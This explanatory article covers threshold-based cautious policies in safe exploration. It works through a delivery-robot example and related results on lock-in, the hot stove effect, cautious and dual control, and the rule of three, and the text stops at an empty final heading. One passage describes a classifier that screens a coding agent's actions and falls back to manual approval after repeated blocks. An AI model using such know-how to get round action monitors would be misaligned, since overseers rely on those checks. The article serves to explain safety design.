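# Threshold-based cautious policies: how a fixed risk cutoff decides which actions an agent ever tries

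## What is a threshold-based cautious policy?

A threshold-based cautious policy is a rule for choosing between a useful action that might do harm and a safer action that achieves less. The system estimates how likely the useful action is to cause harm. If the estimate is at or below a fixed limit, the system takes the useful action, and if the estimate is higher it takes the safer one. Engineers build such rules into robots, vehicles, aircraft and software agents, and doctors follow similar ones when they test the dose of a new drug. ("Policy" has its technical meaning here: a rule that picks an action for each situation.)

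Machine-learning researchers care about these rules because many of their systems learn by trial and error, and some errors are too damaging to risk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists "safe exploration" among five practical problems for the field. Exploration means taking an action partly to learn what it does. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A fixed limit on estimated risk is one of the simplest ways to allow the first kind of experiment and rule out the second.

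### The parts of the rule

For example, a delivery robot might have two routes to its destination, a short aisle that people also use and a longer detour. Driving down the aisle is the **task action**, which the robot would take if safety were no concern. The detour is the **fallback action**, the safer choice when the rule blocks the task action. The **risk estimate** is the robot's current estimate of the probability that a trip down the aisle ends in harm, here a minor collision that everyone recovers from. The **cutoff**, which the robot's designers have set at 5%, is the highest risk estimate at which the robot may still use the aisle. Before each trip, the **switch** compares the risk estimate with the cutoff and picks the route.

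The aisle's true risk is 1% per trip, well under the cutoff, but the robot doesn't know this. It starts from a **prior**, which is its assumption about a risk before it has its own data. This prior counts as 25 imagined trips with one collision, so the first estimate is 1 in 25, or 4%. Each real trip down the aisle adds one to the trip count, and each real collision adds one to the collision count. Taking the detour changes neither count because it provides no information about the aisle.

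Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, formulated the same rule for robots that learn. One program, the task policy, proposes an action, and a second program estimates its risk. If the estimate exceeds the cutoff, a third program, the recovery policy, acts instead. *MESA* (2021) reuses the rule and describes the cutoff as a number between 0 and 1 that the user sets to indicate how much risk the agent may take.

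A robot that makes this comparison many times a second can switch rapidly back and forth between its two policies. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) allows for two cutoffs, a higher one at which the safety policy takes over and a lower one at which it hands control back. The delivery robot decides only once per trip, so a single cutoff is enough.

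### What the risk estimate measures

A figure such as 4% means little until it comes with a harm, a period and an assumption about what the system does next.

For the delivery robot, the harm is a collision and the period is one trip. Other designers have to specify several kinds of harm. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained robot arms on several tasks, and in one simulated task they defined harm to include dropping a nut, moving it out of reach and jamming it during insertion.

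The risk estimate doesn't have to cover a fixed period. Thananjeyan and colleagues set no end date and instead discounted later harms, so that a harm *k* steps ahead counts for γ^*k*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the estimate is the probability that the harm ever happens. With a smaller γ, the estimate is lower than that probability. At γ = 0.9, for instance, a collision that is certain to happen in 30 steps scores 0.9^30, or about 4.2%, which falls below a 5% cutoff. The switch runs again at every step, so it would intervene two steps later, but the cutoff still doesn't correspond to a 5% chance of harm.

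Whether an action is safe can also depend on the actions that follow it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. In their simplified model, the highest safe speed grows with the square root of the remaining distance, so four times the distance allows twice the speed. This limit assumes that the driver then brakes as hard as possible. If the driver doesn't, the same position and speed may be unsafe.

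Risk estimates differ in which policy they assume will control the machine. Thananjeyan and colleagues estimated risk for the system as it actually runs, with the task policy and recovery policy taking turns. Pecqueux-Guézenec and colleagues estimated how well the safety policy alone could recover from the machine's current state. The second estimate of risk can be much lower, because a good safety policy can recover from states where the task policy would fail.

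### Average estimates and upper bounds

The robot's 4% is an average estimate. An **upper-bound rule** instead compares the cutoff with a pessimistic estimate, high enough that the true risk is probably lower. The two kinds of rule can lead to different decisions when there is little evidence.

Suppose the building has a second aisle with a record of 100 collisions in 2,500 trips, so its average risk is also 4%. If the 25 imagined trips for the first aisle count like real ones (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 24), there is a 95% probability that its true risk is below 11.7%. For the second aisle, the same calculation gives about 4.7%. With a 5% cutoff, a rule based on the average allows both aisles, but a rule based on these upper bounds allows only the second. It blocks the first aisle from day one, before any collision has happened there.

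How pessimistic the bound is depends on how the designer computes it. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the Cantelli inequality, which needs only the mean and variance of the believed risk and holds for a distribution of any shape. Because it is so general, it gives a more pessimistic bound, about 21% for the first aisle at the same 95% level. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) uses a margin of error that shrinks as observations accumulate and is infinite wherever the system has no data from similar states. A cutoff on this bound therefore rules out any action in those states.

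An upper bound in this sense allows for what the system doesn't know, so more data about an aisle will lower it even if the aisle never changes. Other pessimistic figures allow for bad luck, which can happen even in a situation the system understands quite well. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues used a figure of this second kind, the average over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes.

Shithil and Liu tested whether it helps to account for how little data supports a risk estimate. Their safety program had one cutoff for estimated risk and another for lack of data, and the robot switched to its recovery policy if either was exceeded. When a real robot arm learned to insert a USB connector using only the risk cutoff, it averaged 32 unsafe events per training run and reached a final success rate of 66%. With both cutoffs, it averaged 15 unsafe events and reached 83%. The extra caution did not reduce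 performance there, but this was one task with three training runs per method, and the safety program had already learned from recorded failures. Shithil and Liu warn that too many false alarms can suppress useful exploration.

### Four cases, two of them visible

Whichever figure the rule uses, the action is either safe or dangerous by the standard of the cutoff, and the rule either allows or blocks it, which gives four cases.

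| | Rule allows the task action | Rule blocks the task action |
|---|---|---|
| **True risk below the cutoff** | Correct pass: outcome seen | **False block**: outcome not seen |
| **True risk above the cutoff** | **False pass**: outcome seen | Correct block: outcome not seen |

A false block keeps the robot out of an aisle that is safe enough, while a false pass sends it down one that is not. The robot gets evidence about the aisle only in the left-hand column, because that is where it drives down the aisle. In the right-hand column, the robot takes the detour and nothing happens, so a false block looks the same as a correct one.

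Even on the left, one trip is little evidence of which row an aisle belongs in. An aisle with a true risk of 10% is a false pass at this cutoff, yet nine in ten trips down it end without a collision. Telling the rows apart takes many trips, and the rule permits them only while the estimated risk stays low.

Learning theorists call this arrangement "apple tasting". Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, describe a shopper who finds out whether an apple is good only by eating it, and an employer who learns more about the applicants it interviews than about those it rejects without an interview. In lending and criminal justice, it is usually called "selective labels". Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give the standard cases: a bank sees repayment only on loans it granted, and a court sees whether a defendant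 reoffends before trial only if a judge released them. Their model uses a fixed threshold, as the robot's rule does, and the outcome is recorded only when the score clears it.

**Lock-in** is a false block that lasts because the blocked action produces no data that could lower its risk estimate. Suppose the true risk of the aisle is 1%, but the delivery robot has a collision on its first trip. The estimate rises to 2 in 26, or 7.7%, so the robot takes the detour from then on. Detour trips add nothing to the aisle's count, so the estimate is still 7.7% a year later. After a false pass, the robot keeps using the aisle, and collisions there can push the estimate up.

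### Where such rules operate

The fallback varies widely by field. Shithil and Liu's robot arm uses a recovery policy that learned from human operators steering the arm out of near-failures. For driving, *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) includes a rule that hands the car to a recovery policy when predicted risk exceeds the threshold. The simplest fallback for a road vehicle is to stop. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest flying a safe circle. They also describe how, in May 2016, an automatic system levelled the wings of a diving F-16 and pulled it up after its student pilot passed out.

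In early trials of cancer drugs, doctors raise the dose from one group of patients to the next and return to a lower dose when the estimated chance of severe side effects passes a set limit. Protection systems in chemical plants and power stations use a pressure or temperature reading in place of a risk estimate and shut the process down when the reading passes its limit.

Software agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, now use a version of this policy too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that screens each action of the company's coding agent and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. A second fallback is manual approval, which resumes after three blocks in a row or twenty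 in total, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*.

### Why designers like a fixed cutoff

A fixed cutoff compares two numbers, and an engineer can add it to a system without rebuilding the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues emphasize this separation because proving that a complicated controller is safe may be infeasible, especially if it is a neural network. Checking a simpler monitor and its backup is easier. The check gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat it when the main controller changes. They see this as a near-term path to certifying autonomous machines. *Certified Control* (2021), on self-driving cars, similarly argues for a simple safety controller as a small trusted base, the limited part of the system on which the safety argument rests.

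The cutoff also gives regulators and users an explicit limit to debate. Civil aviation has long used such limits. Hobbs and colleagues cite one in a billion as the probability that counts as "extremely improbable".

A cutoff of 5% per trip limits the risk of each trip separately, so a robot that made 100 trips at exactly that risk would have a 99.4% chance of at least one collision. That is tolerable in the aisle only because the collisions are minor. The cutoff also applies to the estimated risk, and the true risk can be on the other side of it. Shithil and Liu, whose safety program and recovery policy both learned from limited data, say that their method cannot guarantee zero violations. They calibrated their cutoffs once, on 50 successful and 50 failed runs, and then kept them fixed. The risk cutoff for the USB task was 0.65, presumably because that is where their estimator separated good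 runs from bad ones, not because anyone thinks a 65% chance of damage is acceptable.

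## Why can an overestimate of risk go uncorrected?

The delivery robot's collision on its first trip left it with a risk estimate of 7.7% for an aisle whose true risk is 1%. Fourteen more trips without a collision would bring the estimate down to 2 in 40, exactly the 5% cutoff. At a true risk of 1%, the robot would have an 87% chance of completing all fourteen without a collision, but it never makes these trips because its estimate is above the cutoff.

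Bad luck started the loop here, and a first collision on any of the first fourteen trips would have done the same. A pessimistic prior can start it without bad luck. If the designers had assumed two collisions in 25 imagined trips, the estimate would have begun at 8%, and the robot would never have entered the aisle and so would have recorded no evidence that the prior was wrong.

An underestimate is easier to correct because the robot keeps entering the aisle and observing the results. Suppose another aisle has a true risk of 10% and the robot starts from its usual estimate of 4%. The rule lets it in, and a single collision in the first fourteen trips is enough to push the estimate past the cutoff. The chance of at least one is 77%. If the robot gets through those trips unharmed, it keeps driving, and over a long enough run both the share of trips with collisions and the estimate approach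 10%.

This asymmetry makes the robots' estimates too pessimistic on average, even if every robot counts correctly. Suppose a thousand robots drive in a thousand identical aisles, each with a true risk of 1%. The robots that keep driving end up with estimates near 1%. Those with an early collision stop driving, and their estimates stay between 5.1% and 7.7%. No robots stay at estimates that are too low to balance these, because a robot with unusually few early collisions keeps driving until its estimate approaches 1%. The average estimate across the fleet therefore stays above 1% however long the robots operate.

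The 7.7% estimate is correct on average if the aisles in a large building vary in risk the way the prior assumes. Among all the aisles where the first trip ended in a collision, the average true risk is then exactly 7.7%. But about 36% of those aisles have a true risk below 5%, so their blocks are false blocks.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described this asymmetry in people and organisations and called it the **hot stove effect**, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They argue that any process that repeats what has worked will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are. An organisation can therefore seem averse to risk even if nobody in it dislikes risk. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, gives an everyday example. People go back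 to restaurants they liked and avoid those where they had a bad meal, so they don't find out when a good restaurant just had one bad night.

Denrell and March found that the bias works against new options and risky ones. New options are vulnerable because a single bad outcome changes an estimate more when there is little earlier data. The robot's collision on its first trip nearly doubled its estimate, but after a record of 100 collisions in 2,500 trips, one more would raise the estimate only from 4% to 4.04%.

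A bad experience often leads to fewer tries rather than the complete avoidance that earlier models of this bias assumed. For example, a firm disappointed by graduates of one university may still hire a few of them when it can't fill its places elsewhere. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias persists even when tries only become less frequent.

In his basic two-period model, a learner first tries an option *k* times and averages the payoffs, which vary randomly around a true value of zero with standard deviation σ. If the average is positive, the learner tries the option *h* more times, and otherwise only *l* more times. The learner's final belief is the simple average of all the payoffs observed. With two initial tries, then ten more after a positive average or one more otherwise, the final belief is on average 0.141σ too low, and about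 59% of learners end up below the true value.

The error arises because a learner with an unlucky start makes fewer further tries that could correct its belief. With σ = 1, a learner whose first two payoffs averaged +1 has a total of 2. Ten more tries add zero on average, so its expected final belief is 2/12, or 0.17. A learner whose first two payoffs averaged −1 has a total of −2 and makes only one more try, so its expected final belief is −2/3, or −0.67.

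For this model the average error is

−σ√*k* (*h* − *l*) / (√(2π) (*k* + *l*)(*k* + *h*)).

The error grows with σ, so if two options have the same true value, the error is larger for the more variable one. This fits the bias against risky options. Setting *l* to zero turns the model into a hard cutoff. The table keeps σ = 1 and the same number of tries: two at first, then ten more if the start is good.

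| Further tries after a bad start | Average error | Learners who end up below the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard cutoff) | −0.24 | 68% |
| 1 | −0.14 | 59% |
| 5 | −0.03 | 52% |
| 10 | 0 | 50% |

A single extra try removes about 40% of the error, but the long-run effect matters more. Denrell points out that the bias disappears as tries accumulate. This eventually happens for a learner who makes even one try per period, but never for one who makes none.

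Denrell also proves a general version for any distribution of payoffs, provided that the learner always makes at least one more try after the first *k*, and makes more when the first *k* went better. If the learner makes *n* later tries, the first *k* have a weight of *k*/(*k* + *n*) in the final average. The expected final average equals the true value plus the covariance between this weight and the average of the first *k* payoffs. Because a better start leads to more tries, higher early averages get lower weights, so the covariance is negative and the expected final average is below the true value. A similar result holds for learners who give recent payoffs more weight.

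Most learners can end up pessimistic about an option even when they account for how much data each belief rests on. Denrell studies Bayesian learners, who know how the true values of different options are distributed and weigh their evidence accordingly. Averaged over all options, their beliefs are unbiased whatever rule sets the number of tries, because learners who expected their belief to rise or fall after the next observation would already have changed it. But when payoffs and true values both follow normal distributions, most of these learners end up with a belief below the average of the prior. In Denrell's simulations, 53.4% did when the payoffs were as variable as the true values, and 57.7% did when the payoffs' variance was five times as large. The average belief remains unbiased because the pessimists have little data and stay close to the prior, while the smaller number of optimists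 hold stronger beliefs.

The theorem about the average still applies when the payoff is the absence of a rare accident, but the claims about a majority assume symmetric distributions, and collision outcomes are highly skewed. At a true risk of 1%, about 90% of robots would complete ten trips without a collision, and a plain average of each one's record would put the risk at 0%. Most robots could therefore be slightly too optimistic while a minority is far too pessimistic, and the rule would stop that minority from making the trips that could correct their estimates. The models also assume that the true value never changes and that the learner sees only its own outcomes.

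### The turn-off phenomenon

Control engineers found a similar loop in machines that adjust how strongly they act. *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (Wittenmark, 1971) is a full report on it. The controller doesn't know exactly how strongly its machine responds. In a heater, for example, the temperature rises by the power supplied times a **gain**, plus random noise, and the controller's target is a particular rise *w*. The controller has an estimate *b* of the gain, and the variance *p* measures how uncertain that estimate is.

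If the controller trusted its estimate completely, it would send the signal *w*/*b*. But an error in the gain does more damage when the signal is stronger. With a signal *u*, the expected squared miss is

(*bu* − *w*)² + *pu*² + the variance of the noise.

The middle term penalises strong signals. The signal that makes the sum smallest is

*u* = [*b*² / (*b*² + *p*)] × *w*/*b*.

This is the **cautious control law**. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (Ritschel, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, gives a more general form with terms for other unknown quantities. When *p* is zero, the factor in brackets is 1 and the controller sends the full signal. As *p* grows, the factor shrinks towards zero. The factor depends only on the ratio of *p* to *b*², so a small estimated gain weakens the signal just as a large variance does.

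A weak signal also gives little information, because noise hides the machine's response. *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson, 2026) gives the update for systems of this kind. With one unknown gain and a noise variance of 1, a signal *u* reduces the variance of the gain estimate from *p* to *p*/(1 + *u*²*p*). The information gained is therefore proportional to the square of the signal. The table assumes an estimated gain of 1 and a target of 1, so the full signal is also 1.

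| Variance *p* before the step | Cautious signal | Information, compared with the full signal | *p* after a cautious step | *p* after a full-signal step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 64% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 4% | 3.45 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 1% | 8.26 | 0.90 |

At a variance of 9, the controller most needs to learn about the gain, but its signal carries only a hundredth of the information that a full signal would. If the gain is constant and the estimate stays at 1, the cautious controller takes fifteen steps to get the variance below 1, compared with one step for a full signal.

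This gets much worse if the gain drifts, for instance as the heater ages, because uncertainty builds up between steps. If the drift adds 0.9 to the variance at each step, the variance under cautious control settles at about 27 and the signal at about 3.5% of full strength. A full signal would have held the variance at 1.5. If the drift adds 1 or more per step, the cautious controller's uncertainty keeps growing and its signal fades towards nothing, which is called the **turn-off phenomenon**. Ritschel concludes that cautious control suits systems with constant or nearly constant parameters and is generally unsuitable for systems that vary over time.

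While its risk estimate is at or below a hard cutoff, the robot makes every trip and learns at full speed, without the slowdown the cautious law imposes. Above the cutoff it makes no trips and learns nothing, even if the aisle never changes, whereas a cautious controller with a constant gain would slowly recover. The robot can't make part of a trip, but it could imitate graded caution by using a suspect aisle for one delivery in ten. The fourteen clean trips it needs to recover would then take about 140 deliveries. However, the robot would treat a dangerous aisle the same way, and at a true risk of 10% per trip, fourteen trips would cause 1.4 collisions on average.

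### What dual control adds

The cautious law minimises the expected error of the next step only, so it ignores how a signal could improve later estimates. Any learning is, in Ritschel's word, "accidental". **Dual control**, a term from the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum's 1960 work, plans over many steps and accounts for a signal's effect on both the machine now and the estimate later. A dual controller may send a stronger signal than the next step alone would justify, because reducing uncertainty improves control in later steps.

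The exact solution is rarely practical because the controller has to plan over every state of knowledge it might reach, and the computation grows drastically with the number of unknowns and the length of the plan. Ritschel lists several substitutes that start from the cautious law. Engineers can set a minimum signal strength, limit the uncertainty or add small test signals. They can also add a term to the objective that rewards accurate estimates. *Adaptive dual control*, a 2002 encyclopedia chapter, explains that this term must depend on the signal the controller is about to choose, because otherwise it couldn't influence the choice.

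Wang and colleagues recently proved that an optimal fixed rule exists for a version of the problem with no upper limit on signals or costs, and that standard iterative methods converge to the optimal cost. The best signal for one step may not be best over the long run. Their proof assumes noise that takes a countable set of values instead of the usual bell-curve noise, and they leave open how closely the two versions agree.

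Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, derived an explicit controller for a worst-case version with one input. The controller is given how the system moves by itself but not how it responds to the input, and even the direction of the response may be unknown. When the data are insufficient, the controller adds a random component to its signal. In Rantzer's simulation of an unstable system, the controller stayed idle for three steps because exploring wasn't yet worthwhile. It then randomised its signal for one step, which was enough to identify the response quickly.

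The idle period ended because Rantzer's rule sets a minimum average strength for the signal. That minimum rises as the unstable part of the system grows, and eventually waiting was worse than acting. Nothing similar pushes the delivery robot to change its route, because the detour stays just as acceptable over time.

*Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In the paper, a controller must keep a system close to zero without knowing how strongly the system amplifies its own deviations, while an adversary adds a disturbance of up to 1 at each step. If the unknown amplification lies between −Δ and Δ, the smallest worst-case deviation that any controller can guarantee is 1 + Δ. The controller that achieves this never explores. It tracks which amplification values are still consistent with the data and acts as if the midpoint of that range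 were the true value. A test signal would make the worst case worse, because the system may amplify the signal before the controller can use what it has learned.

Ho measures success by the largest deviation alone, while Rantzer adds up costs over time. In Ho's system the unknown is the amplification, and the controller can learn about it whenever the system is away from zero, whatever action it takes. At a deviation of 4, for example, a single observation narrows the possible values to a range at most 0.5 wide. In Rantzer's system the unknown is how the system responds to control, and the controller can learn about that only by acting. Likewise, an agent can learn about a blocked aisle only by acting.

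### When the error corrects itself

The simplest way to correct an overestimate is for the agent to receive the relevant evidence whichever action it takes, as in Ho's system. If a ceiling camera recorded how other vehicles fared in the aisle, the robot could update its estimate even when it takes the detour.

Feedback after every action can still be too uninformative to correct a mistaken estimate. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) cites pricing research in which a seller observes demand at every price it sets. If the seller always charges the price that currently looks best, it can settle on a wrong one. At such an "uninformative price", sales match what the seller's mistaken beliefs predict, so the error persists.

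Variation between cases can also lead an agent to try different options without planning to explore. Bastani and colleagues studied a decision-maker, such as a doctor with two treatments, who sees the features of each case, picks an option and observes only that option's result. A "greedy" decision-maker always picks the option with the higher estimated reward. This can fail for the same reason as the robot's rule, but Bastani and colleagues proved that it works for two options if the cases vary enough. Roughly, whatever the current estimates are, each option must look best in a varied set of cases.

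The condition is called **covariate diversity**. If *X* is the vector of a case's features, then for every direction *u*, the average of *XX*ᵀ, with cases where *X*ᵀ*u* < 0 counted as zero, must have a smallest eigenvalue of at least some positive number λ₀. This means the cases on either side of any dividing line through the origin must vary in every direction. Each option then has a probability of at least λ₀/*x*² of being the greedy choice at each step, where *x* is the greatest possible length of the feature vector. For example, with a single feature that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, λ₀ is 1/2 and *x* is 1, so each option gets at least half of the cases.

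Under this condition and some standard assumptions, the greedy rule's **regret**, the reward it loses by not always choosing the better option, grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. No method can achieve a better rate. Bastani and colleagues also cite other researchers' test on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy rule beat a wide range of alternatives on more than 400.

This is encouraging for some cautious policies, but the condition is hard to meet. It fails if any feature has the same value in every case, and a baseline risk works like such a feature. If the robot overestimates the aisle's risk by the same large amount at every hour, its estimate will never fall below the cutoff. If the estimate is 9% at midday and 3% at night, the robot will keep making night trips. Whether those trips also lower the midday estimate depends on how the robot generalises across situations.

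A designer may not know in advance whether the cases vary enough, so Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts greedy and tests whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should. It switches to exploring only if the test indicates that an option isn't getting varied enough data.

Forgetting can also end a false block. Denrell and March found that the bias against new and risky options weakens when learning is slower, less precise or less reliably remembered. Suppose the robot reduces the weight of its recorded trips by 1% a day but leaves its prior unchanged. After the collision on the first trip, its estimate falls from 7.7% back towards 4%. After 133 days, when the collision counts for about a quarter of its original weight, the estimate reaches the cutoff and the robot tries the aisle again. With the 8% prior, it never would, because the estimate would move towards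 8%, which is above the cutoff.

Forgetting also weakens justified caution. Once the robot has forgotten enough, it will retry even an aisle with a true risk of 10%. Denrell and March warn that protecting options in this way makes people and organisations more likely to persist with those that really are poor.

Under an upper-bound rule, forgetting old data can even cause the problem. The second aisle met the 5% cutoff because its record of 2,500 trips kept the upper bound at 4.7%. If that aisle closed for repairs and the robot kept discounting its record by 1% a day, the record would count as only about 1,100 trips after about 80 days. The average estimate would still be 4%, but the upper bound would have risen above 5%, so the robot would stay out when the aisle reopened.

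## How often is a safe action excluded for good?

Whether the delivery robot abandons a safe aisle depends mostly on how early its first collision comes. After *n* trips with *k* collisions, its risk estimate is (1 + *k*)/(25 + *n*), which is within the 5% cutoff when *n* is at least 20*k* − 5. So the robot abandons the aisle if its first collision comes by trip 14, its second by trip 34, its third by trip 54, and so on in steps of 20.

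At a true risk of 1%, the chance of a collision in the first 14 trips, which closes the aisle, is 1 − 0.99^14, or 13.1%. Closures at the second collision add 1.5 percentage points, closures at the third add 0.3, and all later ones together add about 0.1. The total is 15.0%, so roughly one robot in seven permanently stops using an aisle whose true risk is one-fifth of the cutoff. Almost all of these closures happen early, and a robot that is still using the aisle after 54 trips has only about a 0.15% chance of ever losing it.

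The total also has an exact formula. After the first 14 trips, each further group of 20 trips raises the permitted number of collisions by one. If the true risk is *p*, a standard result about random walks puts the chance that the collisions never overtake this allowance at (1 − 20*p*)/(1 − *p*)^20. Multiplying by the chance of 14 clean trips, (1 − *p*)^14, gives the chance that the aisle stays open, so

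probability of lock-in = 1 − (1 − 20*p*)/(1 − *p*)^6, for *p* up to 5%.

For an aisle with a true risk of 0.5%, the formula gives a 7% chance of permanent exclusion. The chance rises to 32% at a true risk of 2%, 52% at 3% and 74% at 4%. An aisle with a true risk of exactly 5% meets the designers' standard, but the robot is certain to abandon it eventually, because random variation will at some point push the estimated risk above the cutoff.

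The 1% aisle is therefore a fairly favorable example. Suppose the aisles in a very large building vary in risk exactly as the robot's prior assumes. About 71% of them then have a true risk below 5%, and the robot ends up excluding 35% of those safe aisles. The robot's prior and counts are both correct, so these exclusions come entirely from the rule that stops it from collecting data.

### What a higher cutoff buys

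Raising the cutoff makes lock-in rarer but lets the robot hit more people in aisles that really are dangerous. The table compares the 1% aisle with one whose true risk is 20%, using the same prior for both. The figures come from following every possible sequence of collisions trip by trip.

| Cutoff | Earliest collisions that close the aisle | Chance of losing the 1% aisle for good | Average collisions in the 20% aisle before it closes | Average trips in the 20% aisle |
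|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None needed | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | One in the first 24 trips | 24% | 1.0 | 5 |
| 5% | One in the first 14 trips | 15% | 1.05 | 5 |
| 8% | Two in the first 12 trips | 0.7% | 2.4 | 12 |
| 10% | Two in the first 4 trips | 0.1% | 3.8 | 19 |

With a 2% cutoff, the starting estimate of 4% is too high, so the robot never enters either aisle. With a 5% cutoff, 96% of robots in the dangerous aisle stop after a single collision. With an 8% cutoff, one collision is never enough to exclude an aisle, because even a collision on the first trip gives an estimate of only 7.7%.

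In this example, raising the cutoff from 5% to 8% seems worthwhile, because it cuts the chance of losing the safe aisle by a factor of about twenty and adds only 1.4 collisions in the dangerous one. However, the dangerous aisle's 20% risk is easy to recognise. A less obvious case is an aisle with a true risk of 7%, which counts as safe at the higher cutoff, so the robot may go on using it indefinitely and have about seven collisions in every hundred trips. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious a collision is and how much time the detour wastes.

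### How strong the prior is

The same 4% starting estimate can be based on more or fewer imagined trips, and this number matters about as much as the cutoff. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey of research on learning to choose between two options, gives a formula for it. If designers expect a risk of μ with a standard deviation of σ, their prior is equivalent to μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1 imagined trips. The robot's 25 trips correspond to a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate itself. If designers could narrow this to about 2 points, their prior would be equivalent to about 100 trips.

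If the robot starts with four imagined collisions in 100 imagined trips, one real collision on the first trip raises the estimate only to 5 in 101, just under 5%. The robot now gives up an aisle only if it has two collisions in the first 19 trips, three in the first 39, and so on. The chance of losing the 1% aisle falls from 15% to 2%, while average collisions in the 20% aisle rise from 1.05 to 2.1. With 250 imagined trips, the chance of losing the 1% aisle falls to 0.04%, and average collisions in the 20% aisle rise to 3.9.

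A strong prior therefore protects safe aisles from exclusion, with much the same drawback as a higher cutoff. Unlike a higher cutoff, it keeps the long-run standard at 5%, so the robot still eventually leaves an aisle with a 7% risk. However, someone has to know enough to justify the prior.

### The rule of three and upper bounds

An upper-bound rule needs far more evidence before it allows an action. The robot's starting upper bound on risk is 11.7%, which exceeds even a 10% cutoff, so the chance that it excludes the safe aisle for good is 100%.

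A short calculation shows how many harm-free trials are needed to bound an action's risk. If the true risk is *p*, the chance of *n* harm-free trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher risk would make the clean record even less likely. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small risks, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the **rule of three**.

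Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons when some were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can claim only that the risk is probably below 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1% takes about 300 harm-free trials by the rule, or exactly 299 by the full calculation. For a 5% cutoff, the exact number is 59.

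*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a version of the rule that includes a prior. With one imagined harmful trial and *b* imagined harmless ones, the upper bound after *n* clean trials is about 3/(*n* + *b*), so imagined and real harmless trials count equally. The robot's prior has 24 harmless trips, so 35 clean real trips would bring its bound under 5%, but it can't make any real trips until the bound is already under 5%. The designers would have to include all 59 harmless trips in the prior, which means starting from an average risk estimate of 1 in 60, or 1.7%.

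Even with that start, the bound begins at 4.95%, just under the cutoff, so a single collision in the first 33 trips would push it over. Counting later collisions as well, about 32% of robots would permanently stop using the aisle with a 1% collision risk. That is twice the share under the average rule, even though the designers now assume a risk less than half as high.

The choice of prior can determine whether an action is excluded before there is enough data to judge it. Winkler and colleagues discuss an older example in which radiologists' usual contrast agent, a substance that makes tissues show up on a scan, is known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on its risk, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. A hospital that required this bound to be below 0.15% before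 switching would need to see about 2,000 patients with no serious reactions.

But the hospital may have reason to think that the new agent resembles the old one. Winkler and colleagues model this with a prior that has an average of 0.15% and a 95% chance of being below 0.75%. The prior carries only as much weight as data from 28 patients, yet after the same 167 clean cases the 95% upper bound is 0.11%, so the hospital would now allow the agent that it had found unacceptable on the same evidence.

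The problem remains even with a supposedly neutral prior. Winkler and colleagues compare a family of symmetric priors that statisticians commonly use to represent ignorance. After ten clean trials, the 95% bound ranges from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on which prior the analyst picks. Every prior in the family also assigns a 50% chance to the risk being above one half, which is implausible for a contrast agent or a delivery aisle.

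Winkler and colleagues go further and argue against using pessimistic figures in a decision at all. Their reason came from a medical test on Smith's newborn daughter. She was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gave a cautious upper bound of 0.023% for the test's false-positive rate, which put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. The average estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, put it at 5.3%, so the cautious figure made a serious illness look only about a third as likely.

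A robot would have the same problem if its detour also carried risk. Comparing a pessimistic estimate for the aisle with an average estimate for the detour could lead it to take the more dangerous route. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several bounds. If a route runs through two aisles with equally long clean records, the combined risk has only about a 1.7% chance of exceeding the sum of the two 95% bounds, so a designer who adds them applies a stricter standard than 95% without choosing to.

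This is a good argument for keeping the whole distribution of possible risks, but upper bounds still have a use. When a collision would be catastrophic and the fallback is harmless, it seems reasonable to refuse to rely on 25 imagined trips.

### Even an optimal learner can stop too soon

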